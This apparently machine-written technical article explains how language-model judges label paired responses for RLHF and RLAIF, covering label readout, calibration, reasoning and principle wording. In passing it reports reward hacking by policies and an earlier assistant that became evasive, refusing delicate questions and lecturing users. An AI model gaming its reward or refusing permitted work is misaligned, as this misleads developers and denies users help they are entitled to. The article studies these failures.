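# Language models as judges of paired responses under a stated principle

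## What a preference label is and why models now supply it

A language model can judge text that other models write. It receives a prompt, two responses and a written criterion, called the principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Developers use these choices to train other models and to decide which of two systems does better. People did this work first, and they still do part of it in many projects.

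A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt was judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's opinions on chatbot answers. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The label records that the user preferred the longer answer, but not why. The reason could have been accuracy, courtesy or length, and a model that learns from the label has to infer which.

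A hard label marks the preferred response 1 and the other 0, while a soft label gives each response a probability, such as 0.8 and 0.2. A single human click yields a hard label. A language model can supply soft labels because it computes a probability for every answer it might give.

Developers collect comparisons rather than expert-written answers because, as Liu and colleagues explain, people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is also often no single correct response to imitate.

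### From labels to a trained model

Labels rarely train the final model directly. They usually train a preference model first (many papers call it a reward model), which reads a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score r. Developers typically build it from a pretrained language model by swapping the final layer for one that outputs a number. For each label, training tries to make this loss small:

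−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss subtracts the other response's score from the preferred one's, converts the difference into a probability that the preferred response wins, and penalises the preference model more heavily the lower that probability is. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the model's scores strongly towards the reverse order.

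The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Since the loss depends only on gaps, adding 10 to every score would not change it. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

If a soft label gives the first response a probability p, the loss becomes −p log σ(gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−gap), which is smallest when σ(gap) equals p. Under a hard label, the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows. Under a soft label of 0.8, the loss is smallest when the gap equals the log-odds, log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and it rises if the gap grows further. The judge's probabilities therefore determine both which score should be higher and by how much, so an overconfident judge will produce a preference model that exaggerates the gaps between scores.

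Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model in training, known as the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

average r − τ · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the policy as it was before this stage. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. Without the penalty, a policy can drift into producing text that scores highly but reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking.

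The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model judge does. Everything after the labelling can stay the same. Liu and colleagues describe the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that a model does, which raises two questions: how closely the model's probability approximates the human one, and how the model's bias affects the later steps. Both questions still apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains the policy on the labels themselves, without a separate preference model.

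### Why developers replaced human labels

The obvious reason to use a model is price. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a judge and $0.67 from a person. The judge's figure assumes GPT-4 at its list price of September 2023, a prompt of 830 tokens (the word fragments that models read), 61 tokens of written reasoning, and two passes over every pair, one in each order. The human figure assumes 304 words of reading at a commercial rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. Both estimates are now out of date. They also omit the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the labelling system, so the elevenfold gap was always rough. Still, at those rates, 180,000 labels would cost roughly $11,000 from a judge and $120,000 from people.

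Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used model-generated labels partly for speed in *Constitutional AI*, the Anthropic paper that introduced RLAIF. Human labels become outdated when developers change their minds about what they want, as the group had recently done. For an earlier assistant, they had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response. Flat refusals are almost always harmless, so the labels probably rewarded them, and the assistant became evasive, answering delicate questions with "I can't answer that". The group now wanted an assistant that engages with such questions and explains its objections. Making that change with human labels requires new instructions and a new round of collection, whereas with a model judge developers can rewrite a sentence and run the labelling again.

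The third motive was to put the training goal in writing. Anyone can read a page of principles and object to one of them. RLHF, by contrast, typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, which companies often keep private. Bai and colleagues argue that publishing the labels would not help much, because nobody can read and summarize that many comparisons.

This argument has held up better than the price comparison, but it proves less than it may seem to. People can read the principle, but they can't inspect the judge's interpretation of it as easily, if at all, and the labels reflect that interpretation. Bai and colleagues concede that automating supervision could obscure decisions further, and they offer the judge's written reasoning as a partial remedy. They also admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and would rather see a wider group redevelop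 them.

### Labelling data and scoring systems

A judge that labels training data and a judge that scores finished systems may run on the same prompt. Their mistakes have different consequences.

In training, a wrong label becomes part of the target. Scattered mistakes do limited damage because a preference model fitted to many thousands of labels largely averages them out, but it learns mistakes that lean in one direction. If a judge slightly favours long responses, the preference model learns to score length highly, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards longer responses. Liu and colleagues describe how optimisation concentrates on the responses where the preference model is most wrong in the policy's favour, so an error that looks small on average across the labelled pairs can grow large in the finished model. The policy also begins to write text unlike anything in the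 labelled data, where the preference model's scores have not been checked. High accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that the preference model will score the policy's responses correctly. Once the error is in the policy's weights, the remedy is to relabel the data and retrain.

In an evaluation, a judge's errors change the ranking but not the models being ranked. Random errors add noise, which more prompts will reduce, but a bias towards one system's style raises that system's rank however many prompts the evaluator adds. Anyone who kept the responses can easily correct the mistake by running a different judge over them, provided that nobody has acted on the ranking. Often somebody has. Lee and colleagues asked an off-the-shelf language model to compare several checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) with the starting model, and used its verdicts and their own reading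 of a dozen examples to choose the final policy, so an evaluation error there would have affected a training decision.

### Three founding studies

Much of what researchers know about judges goes back to three studies, and later work keeps returning to their designs.

Bai and colleagues set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They had 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, and generated 140,335 more with a model. For each of these 182,831 prompts, an assistant wrote two responses and a judge, usually a pretrained language model with no further training, compared them under one of 16 principles. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The group then combined these harmlessness labels with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one preference model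 on both. The first RLAIF system therefore still relied on people to judge helpfulness. Crowdworkers compared the finished assistants, which had up to 52 billion parameters, in open-ended conversations.

That design could not isolate the effect of replacing people with a judge. Lee and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, designed their study to do so. They trained one policy on human labels and another on a judge's labels for the same task, then asked human raters to assess the results. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Each task came with an existing set of human preferences, so the researchers could also compare the judge with people pair by pair, on samples of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. For summarisation, they kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident, which removed many of the hard cases.

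Their judges came from PaLM 2, a family of Google models. The largest version did the labelling in the main experiments, while the policies and preference models started from the smallest, so the judge was far bigger than the model it helped to train. They compared three judge sizes only on summarisation. The instructions were looser than Anthropic's principles. The short version amounted to asking which response was better, and the longer one resembled the guidelines that companies give to human annotators.

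In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace human evaluation, which they considered the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and gave every question a follow-up turn. Six models answered, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training. The researchers compared the model judges' verdicts with about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, cast by 58 raters, mostly graduate students. A further 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The study concerns helpfulness and largely leaves out safety. It also combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict, so it tests judging by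 general quality more than judging by a specific principle.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic says it still uses written principles to compare responses. Its January 2026 post, *Claude's new constitution*, states that its model Claude uses the company's constitution to construct several kinds of synthetic training data, including "rankings of possible responses". A ranking gives a preference label for every pair of responses in it, so a ranking of four responses gives six labels. The phrase does not specify whether Claude compares pairs under one principle at a time, as in 2022, or ranks whole sets of responses against the full document.

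The document has also changed. The principles of 2022 were short instructions to a judge. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and states that it plays a "crucial role" in training. Some of that role does not involve preference labels. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic lists training on synthetic documents that accord with the constitution, supervised examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a diverse set of reinforcement learning environments. Preference labels are still used, however. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text, but does not distinguish human labels from AI labels in that description.

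Other work uses rubrics as well as pairwise labels. A rubric is a checklist, often written for one particular prompt, and the judge marks a single response against each item. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a common scoring method in which the judge answers 1 or 0 for each criterion and the reward is the weighted average of these answers. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, a response that meets the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presented rubric scoring as a more interpretable alternative to preference labels and tested it in medicine and science. By December 2025, at least one developer was using it in production training. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that writes long research reports and gets most of its reward in the reinforcement learning stage from a judge trained to apply rubrics. The developers trained a dedicated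 judge because a large general model would have needed dozens of calls to grade one report.

Principles and rubrics are more closely related than this contrast suggests. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to break Anthropic's constitution into rubric items, each with a quotation from the text, a definition of the behaviour and a scale with a description of every level. Rubric-based training also still depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges in such training and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the quality of the trained model.

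Training in mathematics and code often needs no judge, because a program can check the answer or run the tests and return 1 or 0. According to *Judging the Judges*, such verifiable rewards are now standard in both fields. Liu and colleagues regard them as a complement to preference learning, not a replacement, because a program that checks a sum cannot grade the tone, safety or helpfulness of the explanation around it.

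## From prompt to label: how the judge's choice is read out

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To turn these probabilities into a label, the developer usually writes a prompt that stops just before the verdict, so that the next token should be the name of one of the two responses, and then compares the probabilities of the two names.

### Two prompt formats

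The prompt that Bai and colleagues used looks like a multiple-choice exam question. It starts with a line introducing a conversation between a human and an assistant, followed by the conversation. The principle comes next, for instance as a question about which response is less harmful. The two responses are listed under "Options:" and marked (A) and (B). The prompt ends with the unfinished line "The answer is:".

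Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Response A names an app for the job. Response B declines and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. If the principle is to choose the less harmful response, a capable model will put most of its probability on (B) as the next piece of text.

The exam layout suits the judge because a pretrained model without further training continues documents but does not reliably follow instructions. A page that stops after "The answer is:" has an obvious continuation. Bai and colleagues also placed several solved comparisons before the new one. These few-shot examples at least show the model that an answer consists of a letter in brackets.

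Lee and colleagues divided their prompt into four parts. The first is a preamble that describes the task. For summaries, the base preamble tells the model that it is an expert rater and asks it to output 1 or 2. The detailed version first defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a short paragraph each. The second part, which is optional, contains solved examples. The third is the text with its two numbered candidates, and the fourth is an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", after which the next token should be 1 or 2. These judges were instruction-tuned, so the prompt could simply state the task.

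Bai and colleagues put the criterion between the conversation and the options and drew a new principle for each pair, while Lee and colleagues put it at the top of the prompt and kept it the same for the whole task.

In the Google prompt for harmless dialogue, the judge has to choose the *most harmful* response, so "Preferred Response=2" marks response 2 as the one to avoid. Anyone reusing this prompt has to swap the two probabilities before using them as a harmlessness label. Otherwise, every label in the dataset would be inverted.

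### From two log-probabilities to one label

Software that runs language models usually reports log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. If the two answer tokens have log-probabilities a and b, the soft label for the first response is

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b)

where σ is the same function as in the preference model's loss. Take a = −0.9 and b = −1.6. The judge has given the first answer a probability of 0.41 and the second 0.20. Together they make 0.61, and dividing each by that sum gives a label of 0.67 and 0.33.

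The label depends only on the difference between a and b. Log-probabilities of −2.9 and −3.6 would yield the same label, even though the judge would have assigned only 8% of its probability to the two answers together. In the earlier example, the calculation discards the 39% assigned to other tokens, such as a line break, the word "Both", or another spelling of one of the answers.

The developer can count alternative spellings of a verdict by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that express it before normalising, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does. The judge in that study answers yes or no about a single item, but the method also works for A and B. It is limited in practice by the study's commercial interface, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If most of the probability is still on other tokens after this sum, the judge was probably not about to give a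 verdict at that position.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) encountered this problem when it asked judges to reply with one of four letters and examined the first token of the reply. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of continuing text. The other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, so even the most likely had a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. Sometimes the first token was not the chosen letter. Such probabilities reflect how the model formats a reply and give very little information about how close the decision was.

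A readout needs a rule for finding the verdict. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) first look where the requested format puts it. If the judge has ignored the format, they take the last position at which verdict tokens have more than half of the probability, and if there is none, they record a tie. When they run open models without reasoning, they write the beginning of the reply themselves so that the verdict has to come next, which is how "The answer is:" was used in 2022.

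Lee and colleagues preferred to read the judge's choice from its token probabilities rather than search its written response for a verdict. Searching the text would be simpler, but the probabilities were easy to obtain and carried more information, because a written verdict looks the same whether the judge gave its choice a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

### Why soft labels did better than hard ones

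Bai and colleagues tried both kinds of label with a judge that answered without reasoning first, and found that soft labels led to "much better results". They give no figures, but the loss function makes this plausible.

The loss for a soft label p is smallest when the score gap equals the judge's log-odds. For a label of 0.67, that gap is 0.7, the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities, −0.9 and −1.6. The preference model is in effect learning to reproduce this difference. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap, σ(gap) − p, determines how strongly training changes the gap. At a gap of 3, the slope is +0.28, so training narrows the gap.

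With a hard label, training still pushes the scores apart at a gap of 0.7, where the slope is −0.33, and even at a gap of 3, where the slope is only −0.05. Training eventually stops, and labels on similar pairs may narrow the gap, but hard labels still tend to produce wide gaps on pairs where the judge had hardly any preference.

Human labels are also hard (1 or 0), but they do not cause the same trouble because people disagree. If two thirds of annotators prefer a certain kind of response, about two thirds of the labels on such pairs will favour it, and the fitted gap will settle near 0.7. If a judge's probabilities are rounded to 1 and 0, every label favours the same kind of response, and the data no longer reflects the minority's preference.

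Soft labels are only better if the judge's probabilities are well calibrated. For example, among all pairs where the judge gives the first response a probability of 0.7, that response should be better about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected good calibration because earlier research had found it for multiple-choice answers. They checked their 52-billion-parameter judge on comparison questions from their evaluation set and found its labels "reasonably well-calibrated".

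For that check, the researchers had written the conversations and decided which response was better. They took 221 comparisons from earlier work and added 217 harder ones because models already got more than 90% of the first set right. When the judge labelled pairs for training, nobody had decided which response was better. Both responses came from the same model, and in many pairs they may have been almost equally harmless. Good calibration on the evaluation questions makes good calibration on the training pairs more likely, but does not establish it.

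### Reasoning before the verdict

Both groups also had the judge write out its reasoning before choosing. This changes the readout because the verdict is no longer the first thing the model produces.

Lee and colleagues first replaced the ending of the prompt with a request to discuss the candidates and explain which is better, and let the model write up to 512 tokens. They then joined the original prompt, the explanation and the usual ending into a second prompt, and read the probabilities of 1 and 2 as before. Bai and colleagues switched to a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning than the pretrained one. They recast the prompt as a conversation, put several examples with handwritten reasoning first, and began the assistant's reply with the words "Let's think step-by-step".

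In the Anthropic experiments this damaged the soft labels. The reasoning usually states which option is better, and after a sentence such as "so (B) is the less harmful response", the next verdict token is almost certain to be (B). The probabilities came out close to 0 or 1 and were poorly calibrated. A little notation shows where the uncertainty went. If r stands for a piece of reasoning, the judge's overall probability of choosing A is

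p(A) = Σ p(r) · p(A | r)

summed over everything the judge might have written. Without reasoning, the readout measures the left side directly. With one piece of reasoning, it measures a single p(A | r). Suppose the judge would argue for A in 67 of 100 attempts and for B in the other 33, and suppose that each argument settles the verdict with a probability of 0.99. The average over all attempts is 0.67. Any single attempt gives 0.99 or 0.01.

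Bai and colleagues recognised that they would have to sample several chains of thought per label to get soft labels back. Instead, they clamped the probabilities, which took less computation, moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. Limits of 20% and 80% improved the results slightly, and limits of 40% and 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained assistants learned to give more extreme responses.

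| Label after one chain of thought | Target | Score gap at which the loss is smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Unclamped | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Clamped to 20–80% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Clamping keeps the direction of each label and limits its strength, but it can't restore calibration. If nearly all probabilities start near 0 or 1, nearly all labels end up at 0.4 or 0.6. They then act as weaker hard labels, giving an obvious case of harm the same weight as a borderline one. The narrow range may also have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The same preference model learned helpfulness from human comparisons, and capping only the harmlessness labels would make harmlessness count for less in the combined score. That would fit the report of less extreme responses, though the study did not separate this effect from the others.

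### How much the reasoning helped

Reasoning clearly improved the accuracy of Anthropic's larger models on the evaluation questions. The assistant trained on labels produced with reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels produced without it.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning on agreement with human annotators, for three tasks and both preambles. These are their results without solved examples in the prompt:

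| Task and preamble | Verdict only | With reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, base | 76.1% | 77.5% | +1.4 |
| Summarisation, detailed | 77.4% | 78.0% | +0.6 |
| Helpful dialogue, base | 67.8% | 69.1% | +1.3 |
| Helpful dialogue, detailed | 67.6% | 67.8% | +0.2 |
| Harmless dialogue, base | 69.4% | 70.6% | +1.2 |
| Harmless dialogue, detailed | 70.1% | 70.1% | 0.0 |

With the base preamble, reasoning added more than a point on every task. With the detailed preamble, it still helped a little on summarisation but made almost no difference on dialogue. Perhaps the detailed instructions and the reasoning have partly the same effect, since both direct the judge to particular qualities before it decides. The differences are small. On a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, a single agreement rate has a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points. Comparing two prompts on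 the same pairs is more precise, and the three gains with the base preamble all have the same sign, so the benefit is probably real but small.

Agreement also doesn't measure how reasoning changes the judge's confidence. Lee and colleagues round every soft label before computing agreement, so 0.6 counts the same as 0.99. If reasoning helps the judge label one more pair in a hundred correctly but makes it overconfident on the rest, agreement still rises. The preference model, however, learns from the unrounded labels.

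Another experiment in the study shows that these measures are only loosely related. The researchers trained one summarisation policy on labels from the base prompt without reasoning and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The two sets of labels differed by 1.9 points in agreement. Human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, but the preference model used to train that policy predicted human choices on held-out pairs less accurately than the first policy's preference model (74.2% against 77.9%). Overconfident labels could explain the lower accuracy, but the prompts differed in two ways, and it is still unclear why the second policy was better. Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

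### One chain of thought or many

A judge can better estimate the sum over possible reasoning if we sample several chains of thought, read the probabilities after each, and average them. Researchers call this self-consistency. The average should be less extreme than a single reading and less dependent on one bad argument.

The two founding studies got opposite results from averaging over several samples. Bai and colleagues averaged five and saw a small further gain on their evaluation questions. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 on summarisation, and agreement fell compared with a single explanation generated at temperature 0. At that temperature the model always picks the most likely next token, and higher temperatures make the choice more random.

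| Readout | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|
| 1 explanation, temperature 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 explanations, temperature 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 explanations, temperature 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 explanations, temperature 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 explanations, temperature 1.0 | 72.8% |

Using four samples instead of 16 changed the figures by at most 0.4 points, so the temperature seems to matter but the number of samples hardly does. Lee and colleagues suspect that random sampling produces worse explanations. In one of their examples, about a person who adopted kittens infected with the parasite Giardia, the first summary names Giardia and the second mentions only a parasite. At temperature 0, the judge preferred the first summary. At temperature 1.0, it wrongly credited the second with mentioning Giardia and preferred that one. The researchers found no common pattern in the other explanations they examined.

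The studies conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues changed both the number of explanations and the temperature, and compared the result with the judge's best single attempt. Averaging 16 noisy explanations may well be better than using one noisy explanation but worse than using one without sampling noise. If the single chain of thought in the Anthropic comparison was a random sample, averaging five would remove noise that the Google baseline never contained. The Anthropic gain was also measured on 438 questions, which gives a standard error of about two points, so a small improvement is hard to tell from chance.

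Sampling sixteen explanations per pair took 32 passes through the judge, because Lee and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the responses. The extra passes reduced agreement, so a developer in 2023 would have done better to spend the money elsewhere.

### Using the whole distribution

Most evaluations since then have used only the judge's written verdict, which discards the probabilities of the other possible judgments. Wang and colleagues compared the mode, the single most likely judgment, with the mean, which weights every possible judgment by its probability. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They were tested on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench whose better response was known, and on 1,132 pairs with unanimous human ratings from MT-Bench, the evaluation by Zheng and colleagues. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

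The advantage is easiest to see when a judge scores each response separately, from 1 to 9. Suppose one response gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, while another gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6. When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, the most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was right on 72% of those ties. For the open model Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs tied, and the mean was right on 69% of them.

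When the judge chooses between two responses, the mean and the mode give the same winner in any single pass. They can differ once the judge has seen the pair in both orders. Suppose it gives response A a probability of 0.90 in the first pass and 0.40 in the second. The two verdicts cancel out, but the average of 0.65 still favours A. When Llama-3.1-8B could also declare a tie and explained its choice first, combining the two distributions before picking the most likely verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

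Lee and colleagues had already used an averaged score in training. In a variant of their method without a preference model, the judge scored each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward was the mean of the judge's score distribution, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On summarisation, human raters preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained through a preference model with a judge of the same size. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to using the judge directly, and the comparison does not show how much the averaging contributed.

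Wang and colleagues also measured how reasoning affects the distribution. When GPT-4o chose between RewardBench responses, the average standard deviation of its judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.065 to 0.002 if it explained itself first, leaving little variation to average over. The researchers assessed the probabilities by mean squared error, the average of (p − outcome)². A prediction of 0.67 has a squared error of 0.11 if it turns out right and 0.45 if it turns out wrong, and a judge minimises its expected error by reporting its true confidence.

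| Judge and test set | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Squared error with reasoning | Squared error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.6% | 90.5% | 0.094 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 87.3% | 85.9% | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 74.2% | 68.6% | 0.187 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 80.0% | 76.5% | 0.126 | 0.135 |

On MT-Bench, reasoning made GPT-4o right more often but made its probabilities worse. Reasoning would therefore help an evaluator who only needs winners, but might not suit a developer who trains on soft labels. The small model gained on both measures, presumably because it needed the reasoning to compare two long texts. Prometheus-2-7B, an open model built for evaluation, dropped from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, worse than chance, when it had to choose without an explanation.

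Based on these results, Wang and colleagues advise having large judges make pairwise choices without reasoning. That advice is now dated, since GPT-4o is from 2024 and current judges often reason at length before they answer. The study used only one reasoning prompt in each setting, and that prompt asked for a short explanation. The study also did not train any model on the labels, so its case for using soft probabilities in training is based on their accuracy and calibration.

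### Judges whose probabilities are hidden or uninformative

Many users of recent models could not follow the advice anyway. According to *VERDI* (2026), a paper on estimating a judge's confidence, Anthropic's Claude models offered no log-probabilities as of March 2026. OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 returned them only with its reasoning effort set to none. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds that Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from version 3.0 Pro onwards. Some providers that still offer log-probabilities have cut the number of tokens they list. These restrictions mainly affect outside users, since a laboratory that labels data with its own model, or anyone who runs an open one, can still read every probability.

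Access to token probabilities does not solve the problem that Bai and colleagues met in 2022. In *Cherry-pick Override*, the judges filled in a field for reasoning and then a field for the verdict. The written reasoning had usually settled the decision already, so the verdict token only repeated it. The researchers conclude that a near-zero probability for a verdict is not evidence that the judge never considered it. *VERDI* reports a similar effect for judges that reply in JSON, a structured format common in automated evaluation. On two datasets, between 99.4% and 100% of the token probabilities exceeded 0.999, so soft labels computed from them are nearly identical to hard labels.

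Repeated sampling is one way to estimate a judge's preference when token probabilities are unavailable or when the judge reasons before answering. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) asks models to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reads the token probabilities where it can. For the other models, it draws ten answers at temperature 1 and uses their frequencies. The same method works for a choice between two responses. With a reasoning judge, each sample contains new reasoning, so the frequencies estimate the probability of each choice across all the reasoning the judge might produce, while a single token probability reflects only one line of reasoning.

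The estimate is coarse, because a label based on ten samples can take only eleven values. If the judge's true probability is 0.67, the standard error is 0.15, and the samples split evenly about 13% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many calls, each generating its own reasoning. Lee and colleagues also saw losses at high temperatures, but this is a limited warning because their judge's explanations averaged 61 tokens, and a model that reasons for pages can notice and correct a mistake like the one about Giardia. Some current services do not let the user set the temperature.

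Other methods need only a single call. *VERDI* estimates confidence from three structural features of the judge's written reasoning. Its judges check a claim against evidence, which is a more orderly task than choosing between two responses. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* favours confidence that the judge states in words or numbers, because this works across nearly all current models. Stated confidence may not be accurate, though. A developer who wants to train on it should first test it as Bai and colleagues tested token probabilities, by collecting the pairs on which the judge claimed to be, say, 80% sure and counting how often it was right.

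## The principle: its wording, its scope and how many are used

Two responses to the same prompt differ in many ways, such as length, tone, accuracy and how much they would help someone with bad intentions. The principle is the part of the judge's prompt that specifies which of these differences should decide the verdict.

Suppose a user asks how to remove the speed limiter from an electric bicycle. Response A gives correct instructions. Response B is a refusal, explaining that an unrestricted bicycle is illegal on many public roads and may be too fast for its brakes. The judge should choose A if the principle is to prefer the more helpful response, and B if it is to prefer the less harmful one. Either label would be correct under its principle, so readers can't learn much from a label unless they know which principle the judge applied.

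### Vague, compound and negative wording

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles of one to three sentences each. Twelve mention harm in some form. None defines it, although several list examples such as racism or encouraging illegal activity. The other four name qualities such as friendliness or moral awareness, and under one of these, the judge picks the response closest to what Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. The judge has to interpret the principles using what it learned in training. Its interpretation hardly matters when one response is plainly dangerous and the other isn't. In closer cases, harm could mean injury to the user, injury to a stranger or a broken law, and the label may depend on which the judge weighs most heavily.

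A principle that names several qualities can also make the judge's probability ambiguous. One of the 16 principles calls for the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless", without ranking the three qualities. In the bicycle example, A is more helpful and B is more harmless. A probability of 0.5 may mean that the judge rated the responses equal on all three qualities, or that each response was much better on a different one. In both cases, the preference model learns to give the two responses the same score.

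A developer can split such a principle into separate questions, as rubrics do, or add a rule for conflicts. Lee and colleagues used a detailed summarisation prompt with a small rule of this kind, which puts being understandable ahead of being free of grammatical errors. The prompt still ends by asking for a single verdict on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and select principles, classifies 185 of them by whether they are worded positively or negatively and whether they describe a trait or a behaviour. "Choose the more honest response" would describe a trait, while "choose the response that admits what it does not know" would describe a behaviour. A judge can look for a behaviour in the text more easily than a trait.

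Negative wording can also reverse the question, as in the Google prompt for harmless dialogue, where the developer has to swap the two probabilities. Swapping them assumes that the judge treats "more harmful" and "less harmful" as exact opposites, which people may not do. Bai and colleagues suspect that their earlier assistant became evasive partly because crowdworkers had to pick the more *harmful* response at each step of a conversation. Perhaps a rater who is looking for the worse response pays little attention to the merits of the other one, so a flat refusal does as well as a careful explanation.

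Asking the judge both which response is less harmful and which is more harmful would test the assumption. The two probabilities for response 1 should add up to 1. If the judge gives response 1 a probability of 0.75 as the less harmful response and 0.45 as the more harmful one, the sum is 1.20, and something other than harm is raising both probabilities. Averaging 0.75 with 1 − 0.45 gives 0.65, which removes much of that effect but doubles the number of calls.

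### One principle per label, drawn at random

Bai and colleagues labeled each of their 182,831 pairs once, under a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, so each principle was used for about 11,400 pairs. The preference model trained on these labels still behaves roughly as if every pair had been labeled under all 16 principles and the labels combined.

This is because the loss for soft labels is linear in the label p, so the average loss over several labels equals the loss for the average label. For example, four principles might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 that the first response is preferred. If many similar pairs are each labelled under one of the four, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability is the mean, 0.65, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.62. If the judge misreads one principle out of 16, the mistake affects only about a sixteenth of the labels.

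Labelling every pair under all 16 principles would have given the same average with less noise, but taken 2.9 million calls. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, considered such averaging for a later project at Anthropic. They thought it might produce better data, but left it for future work because of the computing it required.

The draw can only average out mistakes that differ between principles. If the judge prefers longer responses under all 16, the preference model will too. The draw also gives a criterion more weight when more principles state it. Two of the 16 ask for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in almost the same words, so that combination counts twice.

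There is little evidence that drawing a principle at random for each label helps. Bai and colleagues report that it made the preference model "notably more robust" than using the same principle for every label, but they give no figures to support this qualitative impression. At a different stage of training, where the assistant criticises and rewrites its own answers, they found that using more principles did not noticeably change the harmlessness scores. They expected more principles to make the rewrites more varied but did not measure this. Kundu and colleagues later adopted the random draw because of the reported gain in robustness.

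A long list may also contain unnecessary principles. *C3AI* started from 58 of Anthropic's principles and 300 conversations about harmlessness, and used a statistical procedure to select 15 principles for training a model. Four of the 15 concern cultural sensitivity. If one principle were drawn at random for each label, with equal probability, those four would be used for about 27% of the labels.

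### Rewriting principles against preachy answers

A principle that covers only harm gives the judge no reason to penalize a response for lecturing the user. A response that scolds the user may even seem safer than one that calmly declines, and models trained too long on such labels became overly harsh. Bai and colleagues therefore rewrote some of the principles. One now includes the instruction to "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", and two others discourage responses that sound accusatory or condescending.

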